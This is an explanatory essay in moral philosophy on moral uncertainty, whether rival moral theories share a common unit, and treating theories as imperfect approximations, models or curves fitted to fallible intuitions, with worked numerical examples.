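# Moral theories as imperfect approximations of an ideal morality, and whether they must be commensurable to be combined

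## Moral theories, uncertainty between them, and the missing common unit

A moral theory is a systematic account of which acts are right or wrong, or better or worse, and why. Philosophers have produced many conflicting theories, and the usual assumption is that at most one of them is true. The approximation view instead treats existing theories as inaccurate but informative representations of an ideal morality, meaning the complete and correct moral theory, whatever that turns out to be. (This is distinct from John Rawls's "ideal theory", which concerns principles for a society whose members comply with them.) On either view, anyone who wants guidance from several theories at once faces the question of whether they share a unit, so that an amount of wrongness on one theory has a definite size on another.

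Three theories will serve as the main examples. Classical utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Kantianism judges acts by Immanuel Kant's Categorical Imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and never to treat a person merely as a means. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought no single principle was enough and gave a list of duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs one has done, return kindnesses, distribute goods fairly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming people. Each duty counts for or against an act, but none always outweighs the others, and only judgement about the particular case can settle a conflict between them.

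Philosophers test theories like these against ordinary moral judgements, which are themselves hard to reconcile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) illustrates this with two cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Most people think a surgeon may not cut up one healthy man to save five patients who need organs, yet they think the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and into one. Both choices weigh one life against five. A utilitarian can easily justify steering the trolley but has difficulty explaining why the surgeon may not kill the healthy man, which a Kantian can easily explain.

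### Expected choiceworthiness

Someone who has followed these debates and remains unsure has moral uncertainty, which differs from uncertainty about facts. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) illustrates the difference with two questions about fish. Whether fish feel pain is a factual question, while whether it is permissible to eat them is a normative one. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know what she ought to do because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

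Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think Alice's moral doubts make no difference. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on her beliefs about the facts, but not on her beliefs about the principles. The hardest case for this view is Jane's choice between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally, but she isn't sure. If it does matter, the risotto is better, and if it doesn't, the two dishes are morally equal. Ordering the foie gras therefore takes a moral risk for no gain, and it is hard to believe that nothing counts against it.

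If moral doubts do count, a person needs a rule for taking them into account, and the leading proposal copies the standard rule for decisions under factual uncertainty. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, gives the set-up precisely. The person considers a finite set of theories, T₁, T₂ and so on, which exclude one another. She has a credence in each, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and her credences add up to 1. Each theory orders the available options by choiceworthiness, meaning how strongly the theory favours an option, all things considered. Where numbers can represent the choiceworthiness of option A on theory Tᵢ, write them as CWᵢ(A). The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

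EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

where C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in Tᵢ. She should choose an option for which this sum is highest.

MacAskill's example is a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and three patients who have the same disease: a man called Greg and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would completely cure either Greg or both chimpanzees. If Susan splits it, Greg gets 99% of the way to health and each chimpanzee 50%. She gives equal credence to two views, that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as human welfare. If a complete cure counts as 100 wherever the patient's welfare matters, splitting the drug scores 99 on the first view and 199 on the second, for an expected 149. Giving everything to Greg scores 100 on both views, and giving everything to the chimpanzees scores 0 and 200, so each has an expected score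 of 100. Splitting the drug therefore has the highest expected score. (MacAskill's table gives the Greg option 0 on the second view, which looks like a slip, since curing Greg is worth 100 there too. Splitting scores highest either way.)

So Susan should split the drug, although she can be certain that splitting is not the best option. Splitting is a close second on both views, while each alternative would be a serious mistake if one of the views were true. If she had simply followed the view she found more likely, she would never have split the drug. This sensitivity to how much is at stake is the method's main attraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the intuition that a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong is better than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity.

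### Ordinal and cardinal theories

The sum only makes sense if the numbers show how much better one option is than another, and for some theories they don't. An ordinal theory only ranks the options, so any numbers in the right order represent it equally well, whether 3, 2, 1 or 1000, 2, 1. A cardinal theory also fixes the relative sizes of the differences between options. For example, the step from the worst option to the middle one might be twice the step from the middle one to the best.

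Utilitarianism is cardinal if well-being comes in amounts. Kantianism, on its face, only sorts acts into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, without ranking them more finely. Nothing in Kant implies that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. Everyday morality is somewhere in between, since people readily agree that one wrong is worse than another but seldom say by how much.

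One could try to put numbers on Kantianism anyway, such as by giving a very large negative score to killing an innocent person. But even if every theory had suitable cardinal numbers, adding them across theories would still require a common unit.

### Carr's vegan example

The philosopher Jennifer Rose Carr illustrates the problem with a person who is deciding whether to go vegan and has 1% credence in one moral theory and 99% in another. Going vegan scores 0 on both theories. Staying non-vegan is terrible on the first theory, where it scores −1000, but slightly better than going vegan on the second, where it scores 3.

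| Option | First theory (credence 0.01) | Second theory (credence 0.99) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go vegan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay non-vegan | −1000 | 3 | −7.03 |
| Stay non-vegan, first theory's numbers divided by 1000 | −1 | 3 | +2.96 |

With the original numbers, staying non-vegan scores 0.01 × (−1000) + 0.99 × 3 = −10 + 2.97 = −7.03, so she should go vegan. Dividing all of the first theory's numbers by 1000 changes the score to −0.01 + 2.97 = +2.96, so she should carry on eating meat.

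Dividing the theory's scores by 1000 changes neither the theory nor her credences. Suppose it had scored some broken promise at −10 and staying non-vegan at −1000, a hundred times as bad. After the division, the scores are −0.01 and −1, and the ratio is the same. The division preserves every ranking and every ratio of differences within the theory. A much smaller change of scale would also flip the advice. If the first theory's scores are multiplied by k, the expected score of staying non-vegan is 2.97 − 10k, so the advice changes once k drops below 0.297. The advice therefore depends on the choice of scale, which neither the theory nor the person's credences determine.

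Mathematicians call a change of scale like this a positive affine transformation. It replaces every score CW with k × CW + c, where k is greater than 0 and c is any number. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example, with k = 1.8 and c = 32. The conversion changes almost every reading, but the gap between 10°C and 30°C is twice the gap between 10°C and 20°C on both scales. A theory is cardinal, as the term is used here, if its scores mean the same thing after any such change.

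The constant c raises every option's expected score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison between options. If we add 500 to both of the first theory's scores in Carr's example, going vegan gets 500 and staying non-vegan gets −500. The expected scores become 5 and −2.03, which are still 7.03 apart. The multiplier k does affect the comparison, because it scales one theory's differences relative to the other's. Theories therefore don't have to agree on where zero lies, but their units have to match. MacAskill and colleagues call two theories unit-comparable when it is meaningful to say that a difference between two options on one theory is some number of times as large as a difference between two options on the other. This is the kind of commensurability the expected sum requires.

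The −1000 does not by itself show that eating animals is an atrocity according to the first theory. An act is an atrocity only by comparison with other acts, and rescaling the theory shrinks the numbers for those acts too. In orthodox expected utility theory, the numbers only represent a ranking of options, including risky ones, so the −1000 represents no further fact. Philosophers who think every theory refers to one universal scale of moral choiceworthiness have to reject this understanding of the numbers, and then explain how anyone could find out where on the scale a given theory's verdicts fall. Carr's own response, which Aboodi disputes, is to work out the expected value of each option without going through theories at all.

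### Hudson's hedons and reals

James Hudson argued in 1989 that no common unit exists. Suppose a person divides her credence between two theories of what is good in itself. On one, only pleasure is good, and on the other, only self-realization, the development of a person's capacities, is good. Pleasure is measured in hedons and self-realization in "reals". If one of her options would produce more hedons and the other more reals, she needs to know how many hedons are worth one real to calculate the expected value of each option.

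The pleasure theory can't supply the exchange rate, because on that theory a real has no value in itself, so no number of reals would add up to one hedon. The self-realization theory can't supply it either, because on that theory a hedon has no value in itself. She has no credence in a third theory on which both goods have value and can be traded off against each other. If she did, that theory would be another entry in the sum, with its own unit. Hudson concludes that the question of what the rate is has no answer, and without a rate the expected sum is undefined.

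More familiar pairs of theories have the same difficulty. Suppose someone is evenly torn between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent, and can save five people by killing one. The sum favours killing if saving four lives on net matters more on utilitarianism than one forbidden killing does on the other theory, and it isn't clear what would make that true or false. Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden have concluded that the problem cannot be solved. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, which assesses the prospects for treating moral uncertainty more or less like factual uncertainty, even Sepielli counts the problem among the most serious worries about doing so.

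Hudson's argument is strong against the pair of theories he chose, but it generalizes less well than it seems to. It shows that neither theory contains an exchange rate with the other. Sometimes something outside the disagreement provides one. Susan could add up her columns because a cure for Greg was worth 100 whichever view of chimpanzees was true, and it would be odd to insist that Greg's health might be worth a thousand times more on one view than on the other. The two views' agreement about Greg fixed the unit, whereas Hudson's theories, which measure value in hedons and reals, have no such overlap. It is much less clear whether utilitarianism and Kantianism overlap enough, and a method that works only for closely related theories would be little help to someone who doubts all of them.

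### Two things called incommensurability

Philosophers also use the word "incommensurable" for something that happens inside a single theory. A theory might recognize both freedom and security as values and supply no rate at which a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. Some pairs of options then have no ranking: neither is better, and they aren't equally good either. The usual argument for that last part uses a small improvement. Suppose a career in teaching and a career in banking seem to be such a pair, and suppose they were exactly equal in value. Five cents a year on the banker's salary would then make banking the better career. Few people can believe that five cents settles it, so the two were not equal to begin with. (Others reply that one career was better all along and nobody knows which, or that "better" is simply vague here.)

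In Hudson's example, each theory can compare any two options, the pleasure theory by counting hedons and the self-realization theory by counting reals. But there is no rate for converting hedons into reals, and two theories can lack such a rate even when each can compare all options on its own. The reverse also seems possible. MacAskill and colleagues credit Erik Carlson with showing that a theory can measure differences between some options while leaving others incomparable, and two theories of that kind might still assign the same value to a unit of welfare. An argument that values are incommensurable therefore does not by itself show that theories are. Whether the ideal morality itself contains incommensurable values is a separate question.

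### True theories and informative ones

The standard treatment also assumes that the theories exclude one another and that a credence of 0.01 in a theory means a 1% chance that it is true. But a person may reasonably doubt that any existing theory is true in every detail. Most of her credence should then go to theories that nobody has formulated, which have no scores to enter in the sum. MacAskill and colleagues reduce this problem by letting a "theory" stand for a partial theory, or for a single consideration such as whether killing is as bad as letting die. Even so, her credence is in a claim that is either true or false, and a claim she is sure is false gets no weight.

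Under the standard treatment, a person asks how likely each theory is to be true. On the approximation view, she asks what each theory, though false, indicates about the ideal morality. She could be certain that the first theory in Carr's example is false, give it zero credence in the expected sum, and still count its harsh verdict on meat-eating as some evidence that the ideal morality condemns it too.

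## What it means for a moral theory to approximate an ideal morality

On the approximation view there is one ideal morality (some philosophers doubt even that), and each existing theory represents it with some error. Suppose the ideal morality gives every option in every situation a true choiceworthiness. A theory gives each option a figure of its own, and the gap between the two figures is the theory's error. Over a range of cases, the error has two parts:

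theory's figure = true figure + bias + noise

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is error that varies from case to case without a pattern. The invented figures below show how wrong it would be to break each of four promises.

| | Promise 1 | Promise 2 | Promise 3 | Promise 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal morality | 8 | 12 | 10 | 6 | – |
| Biased theory | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
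| Noisy theory | 11 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The biased theory might be a form of utilitarianism that always gives promises too little weight. The noisy one might be Ross's, which leaves people to weigh duties using their own judgement, which may be too strict in one case and too lenient in another.

Which theory is more useful depends on the question. The biased theory ranks the four promises in the right order, while the noisy one puts the most serious promise third. But suppose that breaking any one of the promises would do good worth 7. According to the ideal morality, only promise 4 should then be broken. The noisy theory gives the same result, while the biased theory wrongly implies that promises 1 and 3 should be broken as well.

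Nobody can fill in the top row of such a table. Subtracting one row from another also requires the theory and the ideal morality to share a unit, and Carr's example lacked a shared unit. For a theory that only ranks options, we can instead count the pairs it ranks in the wrong order, which requires no common unit. The noisy theory gets two of the six pairs of promises wrong, and the biased theory gets none wrong.

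### Credence and reliability

A theory's reliability, unlike a credence in it, measures how close it tends to come to the truth, so even a theory that is certainly false can be highly reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) illustrates this with the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. The claim that there are nine is false, but it is much closer to the truth than the claim that there are nine billion. It is arguably also closer to the whole truth than the true claim that the number is not nine, which is almost uninformative.

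Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who first worked on this problem, stressed that the more a theory asserts, the less likely it is to be true. "Some acts are wrong" is about as likely to be true as a moral claim can be, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Ross's list of duties asserts far more, so it is much less likely to be exactly right, but it is also much more useful.

Suppose a person is sure that utilitarianism is false but thinks its verdicts are correct for 80% of wrong acts and 80% of permissible acts. If her credence that a particular act is wrong is 50%, learning that it is wrong according to utilitarianism should raise that credence to 80%. If she had started at 10%, the same verdict would raise it to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

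Unlike credences, reliabilities also don't have to add up to 1. Two theories that exclude one another can both be right 80% of the time. Reliability may vary by subject, so that a theory does well on promises but badly on the treatment of animals. Even a theory that was right only 20% of the time about whether acts are wrong would be informative, since one could reverse its verdicts.

### Verdicts, sizes and explanations

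A theory can be nearly right about which acts are wrong but far off about how wrong they are. For example, it might correctly rank murder as worse than lying but make the difference a thousand times too large. It can also be right about which acts are wrong, and how wrong they are, for the wrong reasons.

A man has borrowed money from a friend, promised to repay it, and could get away with keeping it. A Kantian thinks he must repay because keeping the money would treat the friend merely as a means. A rule utilitarian, who thinks people should follow the rules that would produce the most well-being if everyone accepted them, also thinks he must repay, but her reason is that people are better off when they can rely on promises. Suppose the two agree in this way about every promise anyone has ever made. (Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of such rival theories do converge.) Their theories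 would then match in their verdicts but differ on why breaking a promise is wrong.

The difference would matter if circumstances changed. A cheap insurance scheme might, for example, cover every loss from a broken promise, so that a rule requiring people to keep their word no longer increased well-being. The rule utilitarian would then have to let the man keep the money, while the Kantian would not. A theory with the right explanation is therefore a better guide to cases nobody has considered yet.

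Roussos (2022), in *Modelling in Normative Ethics*, observes that success at prediction and success at explanation do not always go together in science either, and expects some accounts in ethics to give right answers without convincingly explaining why they are right. Theorists want both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral theory lists explanatory depth, simplicity, coherence and accuracy among their aims. If the ideal morality is complicated, a simple theory will lose some accuracy.

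### Theories as models

Roussos's paper develops a comparison between moral theories and scientific models. A model, as he uses the word, is an idealised representation of some target, which a researcher studies as a proxy for the target itself. His opening example is a pond full of fish. If N is the number of fish, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the model predicts each month's N from the previous month's:

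next N = 4 × N × (1 − N)

The equation leaves out fishing and the differences between individual fish, and it treats time as a series of monthly jumps. It can also give badly wrong results. If the pond starts half full, the equation predicts a full pond after one month (4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1) and no fish after two (4 × 1 × 0 = 0). Modellers call such a result an artefact, meaning a feature of the model that corresponds to nothing in the target. They look for artefacts by varying the simplifying assumptions and checking which results still hold, and Roussos thinks moral philosophers should do the same.

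Two good models of the same thing can contradict each other. Scientists can represent water as a continuous fluid to predict how waves travel, and as a collection of separate particles to explain how a drop of ink spreads. Water can't be both, but each model works for its purpose, and someone with both understands water better than someone with only one. Roussos suggests that utilitarianism and Kantianism might be related in the same way. Scientists who work with models expect to have several that conflict, which is a reason to doubt the philosopher Annette Baier's view that the large number of conflicting moral theories is a sign that the project of moral theory is unlikely to succeed.

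The comparison with physics is limited because physicists know what water is made of and can explain why treating it as continuous works for waves. Nobody has a comparable account of morality that would show where utilitarianism should succeed and where it should fail. Roussos also offers a different reading, in which utilitarianism and Kantianism are theories, and philosophers need models to apply them to particular situations, much as a physicist needs a simplified model of a cannonball to apply Newton's laws. That reading doesn't support the approximation view, because it is compatible with one of the theories being exactly true.

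If theories are models, some familiar objections to them become weaker. Philosophers usually attack a theory by finding a case in which its verdict is clearly wrong, but rough ramps don't refute a model of a frictionless ramp. However, a defender could dismiss any objection this way, and if a theory sometimes permits torturing children, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about anything else. Roussos replies that every available theory has some terrible implication, and that a modeller must give a principled account of which cases the model covers. He adds that a rival that does equally well on the shared cases and also condemns the torture is the better model.

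Prioritarianism shows what a principled restriction might look like. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that this goes wrong when only one child is involved and it is uncertain how that child's life will turn out, because giving extra weight to the bad outcome treats a trade-off within one life as a conflict between two people. A prioritarian could answer that the view models how to weigh different people's competing interests, so it was never meant for cases with one person. This answer is reasonable because the restriction follows from the model's purpose. It would be much weaker if the restriction served only to escape the objection.

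Roussos does not claim that all moral philosophy is modelling, or defend modelling against other methods. Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, go further and argue that moral philosophers should adopt modelling more widely. Wagner, in *Ethical theories as multiple models*, thinks clinicians could use several theories together, as partial and simplified descriptions of the same moral problem.

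Sotala (2009), in the blog post *Ethics as a black box function*, also treats moral theories as models, but of a person's moral intuitions. He compares these intuitions to a function that takes a situation's circumstances as input and gives a moral judgement as output. People can't see inside the function, so they build models of it, which sometimes mispredict its output. Someone might think that maximizing total welfare is always best, and then find that she doesn't want to do so when it would hurt her friends.

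Sotala judges a moral theory by how well it predicts a person's own intuitions, not by how close it comes to a moral truth independent of them. If a theory conflicts with her considered reaction, the theory is therefore wrong by definition, whereas on the approximation view her reaction might be the mistake. Sotala also notes that some people follow their theory even where it mispredicts their intuitions, and that with enough practice their intuitions may shift towards the theory, which would make it more accurate even though the theory itself hadn't changed.

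Suikkanen, in *Ethical theories as methods of ethics*, doubts that theories such as consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, can be true or correct. Consequentialism is so flexible that philosophers can build versions of it to match quite different moral opinions. Suikkanen concludes that we should treat such frameworks as ways of thinking about difficult moral problems, and that different problems may call for different frameworks. If he is right, consequentialism in general has no reliability, because it has no fixed set of verdicts to compare with the truth. Classical utilitarianism is more definite, so the approximation view should assign reliabilities to specific theories like this one rather than to whole families of theories.

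### Theories as estimators

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for turning data into a guess about an unknown quantity. A moral theory could likewise use judgements about cases to estimate what a person truly ought to do. Errors are easier to compare in this version than in the modelling version, because all the theories estimate the same thing instead of each serving its own purpose. Statisticians often score an estimator by its mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance of the noise. In the promise example, the biased theory scores 16 and the noisy one 6.5, so the noisy theory has the lower error, although it ranked the promises worse.

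Different estimators suit different conditions, and the same may be true of moral theories. Someone with good evidence about the consequences of her actions might do well to trust a utilitarian calculation. If she has a strong motive to misjudge those consequences, she might do better to follow a fixed rule, such as one against lying. She could also use several theories with different biases, as statisticians combine estimators into an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that the case needs more thought.

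### Miller's argument about closeness

All of this assumes that "close to the truth" has a definite meaning. Popper tried to define it in the 1960s to explain how science could progress by replacing one false theory with another. On his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it adds true consequences without adding false ones, or removes false consequences without removing true ones.

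In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Suppose a moral theory has the false consequence that lying is always permissible. If we add the truth that people should keep their promises, the theory also gains a new false consequence, namely that lying is always permissible and people should keep their promises. Similarly, removing a false consequence always removes a true one too, as long as the theory remains false.

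Tichý proposed counting mistakes about basic features instead. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one mistake, and a forecast of cold, dry and still weather makes three. Miller objected that the count depends on the language. We can call weather "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The words "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" can describe all the same kinds of weather, but in these terms the first forecast makes three mistakes and the second makes one.

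| | Ordinary description | Mistakes | New description | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Forecast A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Forecast B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Forecast C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

Complaining that "minnesotan" is an artificial compound of "hot" and "rainy" doesn't help, because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "either hot and minnesotan or cold and not minnesotan" and make the same complaint about it.

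The argument carries over to ethics. Suppose that lying, breaking promises and ignoring starving strangers are all wrong. Theory A permits lying but forbids the other two, and theory B permits all three. If we ask whether each act is wrong, A makes one mistake and B makes three. But we could instead ask whether lying is wrong, whether breaking promises has the same moral status as lying, and whether ignoring starving strangers has the same moral status as lying. A then gets all three questions wrong, and B gets only the first wrong.

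One reply to Miller is that only some concepts mark real divisions in the world, so we should count mistakes about rain and ignore mistakes about minnesotan weather. In science, the best fundamental physics offers some guidance about which concepts those are, but moral theories disagree about which ones they are in ethics. A utilitarian takes well-being as basic and a Kantian takes something like respect for persons, so each would score the two theories by a different list of features. A person could divide her credence between the lists and average the scores, but the reliabilities would then partly depend on how plausible she already found each theory's picture of morality.

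Tichý replied instead that "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, minnesotan and arizonan" don't mean the same thing. On his view, a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities lie next to it. Forecast A is one step from the truth in the ordinary language and three steps away in the new one, so the descriptions in the two languages can't all be equivalent. This removes the contradiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness points out an awkward result. Two people could respond to the same weather with corresponding forecasts, and one would be close to the truth while the other was far from it. In ethics, closeness within a Kantian framework and closeness within a utilitarian one would then have no common measure.

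A more modest reply may be enough for someone who mainly wants guidance. She needs to know how often a theory would select the right option in the choices she will actually face, and those choices determine which questions to count. They may include whether to lie to her employer, but not whether lying and ignoring the starving have the same moral status. She still has to decide how much a mistake about killing should count compared with a mistake about a white lie, but that is a smaller problem than Miller's. The reply does little to help us judge how close a theory's explanations are to those of the ideal morality, since a theory's choice of basic concepts is a large part of its explanation.

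### Estimating closeness without knowing the truth

A definition of closeness doesn't reveal how close any theory is. Ilkka Niiniluoto, a Finnish philosopher of science, proposed estimating it like any other unknown quantity. List the candidates for the whole truth as C₁, C₂ and so on, work out how close theory T would be if each were true, and weight the results by the candidates' probabilities:

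expected closeness of T = closeness(T, C₁) × P(C₁) + closeness(T, C₂) × P(C₂) + …

Suppose a person considers three candidates for the ideal morality, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and utilitarian verdicts agree with them in 90%, 80% and 60% of the cases she expects to face. The expected reliability of utilitarianism is then 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.81, although her credence in it is 0 because it isn't one of the three candidates. Like expected choiceworthiness, expected reliability is a probability-weighted sum, but it adds percentages of correct verdicts, which already share a unit.

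The candidates are complete moral theories, and nobody has written one down. A rougher method is to test a theory on cases where we are already confident of the answer, such as whether a surgeon may kill a healthy man for his organs, and assume that it will do as well on harder ones.

Tichý's approach is harder to apply to moral theories than to weather forecasts, because it compares the actual world with the possible worlds in which a claim is true. Many philosophers think that a false basic moral principle is false in every possible world, just as 7 + 5 = 13 is, which would leave no worlds to compare. But 7 + 5 = 13 seems closer to the truth than 7 + 5 = 113, so closeness must depend on more than possible worlds. For moral theories, the natural substitute is the set of candidates that a person can't rule out, whether or not they are strictly possible.

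Correcting a theory doesn't always bring it closer to the truth. Someone who believes there are either 7 planets or 100, and then learns there are more than 7, will conclude that there are 100. The same can happen to a moral theory whose errors offset each other. It might give promises no weight of their own but too much weight to the disappointment that broken promises cause. Correcting only the weight on disappointment would make its verdicts about promises worse.

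### Theories that leave no room for error

Utilitarians think that nothing matters except well-being and the means to it. If promises matter even slightly in themselves, that is false, but it can still be close to the truth, because closeness depends on a theory's content and not on what its supporters claim for it. The claim that there are exactly nine planets is also false but close to the truth, since there are eight. Newton's laws are exact and, strictly speaking, false, yet engineers rely on them every day.

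The objection has more force against utilitarianism as an explanation. "Only well-being matters" could be far from the truth about why acts are right even if nine in ten utilitarian verdicts were correct. But if the reasons behind the verdicts are wrong, why would the verdicts be any good? Newton's laws give good results at speeds far below that of light because relativity theory gives almost the same results there. Nobody can derive utilitarianism from the ideal morality in this way. If its verdicts are mostly right, the most likely reason is that philosophers developed and tested it against moral judgements that were already mostly right.

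## Theories as curves fitted to unreliable intuitions

Philosophers test moral theories mostly against intuitions, such as the reaction that a surgeon may not kill a healthy man for his organs, which most people have before they can give an argument for it. Some intuitions are mistaken, and a theory built to match them will take on some of their mistakes. Scientists have the same problem when they look for a simple rule behind imperfect measurements, and they understand fairly well how the errors affect the rule.

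Suppose the wrongness of breaking a promise depends only on how many people it lets down, and each person adds 2. Someone who doesn't know this considers promises to one, two, three and four people, and judges the wrongness of breaking them to be 2, 5, 5 and 8. Her second judgement is 1 too high and her third is 1 too low. She wants a rule that also covers larger groups.

One option is the straight line that comes closest to her four judgements, which makes the wrongness 0.5 plus 1.8 for each person. It misses all four slightly. If she wants a perfect match, she can always get one. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, explains that for any n measurements there is an equation with n adjustable numbers whose curve goes through every one of them. Hers has four, and for x people it is

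wrongness = x³ − 7.5x² + 18.5x − 10

| People let down | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True wrongness | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Her judgement | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | – | – |
| Straight line | 2.3 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| Cubic equation | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 20 | 425 |

The cubic equation matches every judgement, but it implies that breaking a promise to ten people is more than twenty times as wrong as it really is. It overfits the data, which means it follows the errors as well as the pattern behind them. The line fits her judgements less closely, but for two and three people it is closer to the truth than her judgements are.

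The cubic is also very sensitive to individual judgements. If she had correctly judged the wrongness of breaking a promise to three people as 6, the cubic's prediction for five people would have dropped from 20 to 14, while the line's would have risen from 9.5 to 10. A rule can also be too simple. "Breaking any promise has a wrongness of 5" hardly changes when one judgement does, but it overstates the wrongness for small groups and understates it for large ones, however many judgements she collects.

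### Why more error favours simpler rules

In *Why Health Is Not Special*, the economist Hanson (2002) applies the Bayesian treatment of curve fitting to ethics. In this treatment, a hypothesis consists of a curve and a description of the errors that make the data deviate from it. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is how probable it seemed before the data, and a likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if it were true. The best hypothesis has the highest product of prior and likelihood.

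Suppose the woman thought the line ten times as probable as the cubic before she made her four judgements, and her errors follow a bell curve. Which rule she should now prefer depends on how large she expects the errors to be:

| Typical size of error | How many times higher the cubic's likelihood is | Result after including the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22,000 | Cubic ahead by 2,200 to 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | Line ahead by 4 to 1 |
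| 2 | 1.3 | Line ahead by 8 to 1 |

The line misses her judgements by 0.9 at two and three people. If her judgements are usually right to within 0.3, those misses are hard to explain, and the curve probably does bend there. But if her judgements are often off by 1 or 2, she should expect misses of that size. Hanson says that large errors make the data jump around locally, which makes a real bend harder to detect.

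In a doctoral thesis on the importance of shaping the far future, Beckstead (2013) credits Hanson with the idea and makes it more general. The more error people expect in their data, he argues, the more they should rely on their priors. A scientist learns nothing from a measuring device that always shows "6", so she is left with what she believed before. Larger errors therefore favour simpler theories only if the priors do. Someone who began by thinking a cubic curve ten times as probable as a straight line would still believe in the cubic if the errors were large enough. Some moral philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin, doubt that simplicity is a good guide in ethics.

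Williamson gives a reason for choosing stiffer rules that doesn't depend on the truth being simple. A rule flexible enough to match anything will also match the mistakes, so it won't reveal them. The woman can see that her judgements about two and three people don't fit the line and reconsider them, but she would have no reason to do so if she used the cubic.

### Reflective equilibrium

In Hanson's version of moral philosophy, the data points are intuitions about what it is right to do in particular circumstances, and the curves are sets of principles. The prior covers every reason for favouring some principles over others except those intuitions. (Beckstead also counts intuitions about general principles as data.)

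Most moral philosophers already use a method something like this. Rawls called its goal reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by moving back and forth between her principles and her judgements about cases, revising either, until they fit together. He expected her judgements to contain some "irregularities and distortions", and thought she might well revise one that conflicted with her principles, especially if she could explain how she came to make the mistake. Hanson treats reflective equilibrium as the result of a process like curve fitting, and the person's resulting principles as her best estimate of the moral truth.

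The comparison adds an explicit assumption about error. Two people with the same intuitions can reach quite different equilibria. One who expects large errors and starts out strongly favouring utilitarianism will probably remain a utilitarian. Another, who expects only small or rare errors and doesn't care about simplicity, will accept nearly all her intuitions about cases. Both will have principles and judgements that fit together, so the fit can't show which of them is right, just as the cubic equation's perfect fit to the four promise judgements doesn't show that the equation is right.

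Some philosophers would object that statistics has no place in ethics because moral truths, like mathematical ones, don't depend on observation. Beckstead questions whether moral philosophy is like this, but mainly replies that statistical methods work for mathematics too. Suppose someone can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous, so she checks many examples with a test for continuity that fails 20% of the time. If every example so far has agreed with the claim, how confident she should be still depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with and on how her test goes wrong.

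### Overfitting in moral philosophy

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers illustrates overfitting with Kant's view of marriage. Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means applies to women and men alike, and seems to condemn marriages in which the husband rules the wife. Most people around Kant saw nothing wrong with such marriages. A philosopher could match that judgement by adding a clause about the superiority of husbands. Powers thinks Kant's theory has this form, though Kant did not necessarily reason this way. The clause fits one bad data point and gives bad results elsewhere, such as on women's incomes and their place in public life.

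Philosophers who write about runaway trolleys may be doing something similar. They propose a principle, find a case it gets wrong, and add a condition to handle it. In one of Frances Kamm's cases, a tractor is also heading for the five people on the track. If someone diverts the trolley, it will hit a person whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that a model of when to harm one person to save many may not need to fit cases like this. Williamson points out that even if each intuition is probably right, a large set of them almost certainly contains mistakes. If a hundred judgements each had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the chance that all hundred were right would be about 0.6%.

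Beckstead concludes that a few counterexamples are weak evidence against a theory that otherwise does well. He has seen philosophers reject utilitarian views of value mainly because of the intuition that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. Variations on the headache case add little evidence, because whatever distorts the first judgement probably distorts the others too. A strong case against a theory would require several different kinds of counterexample.

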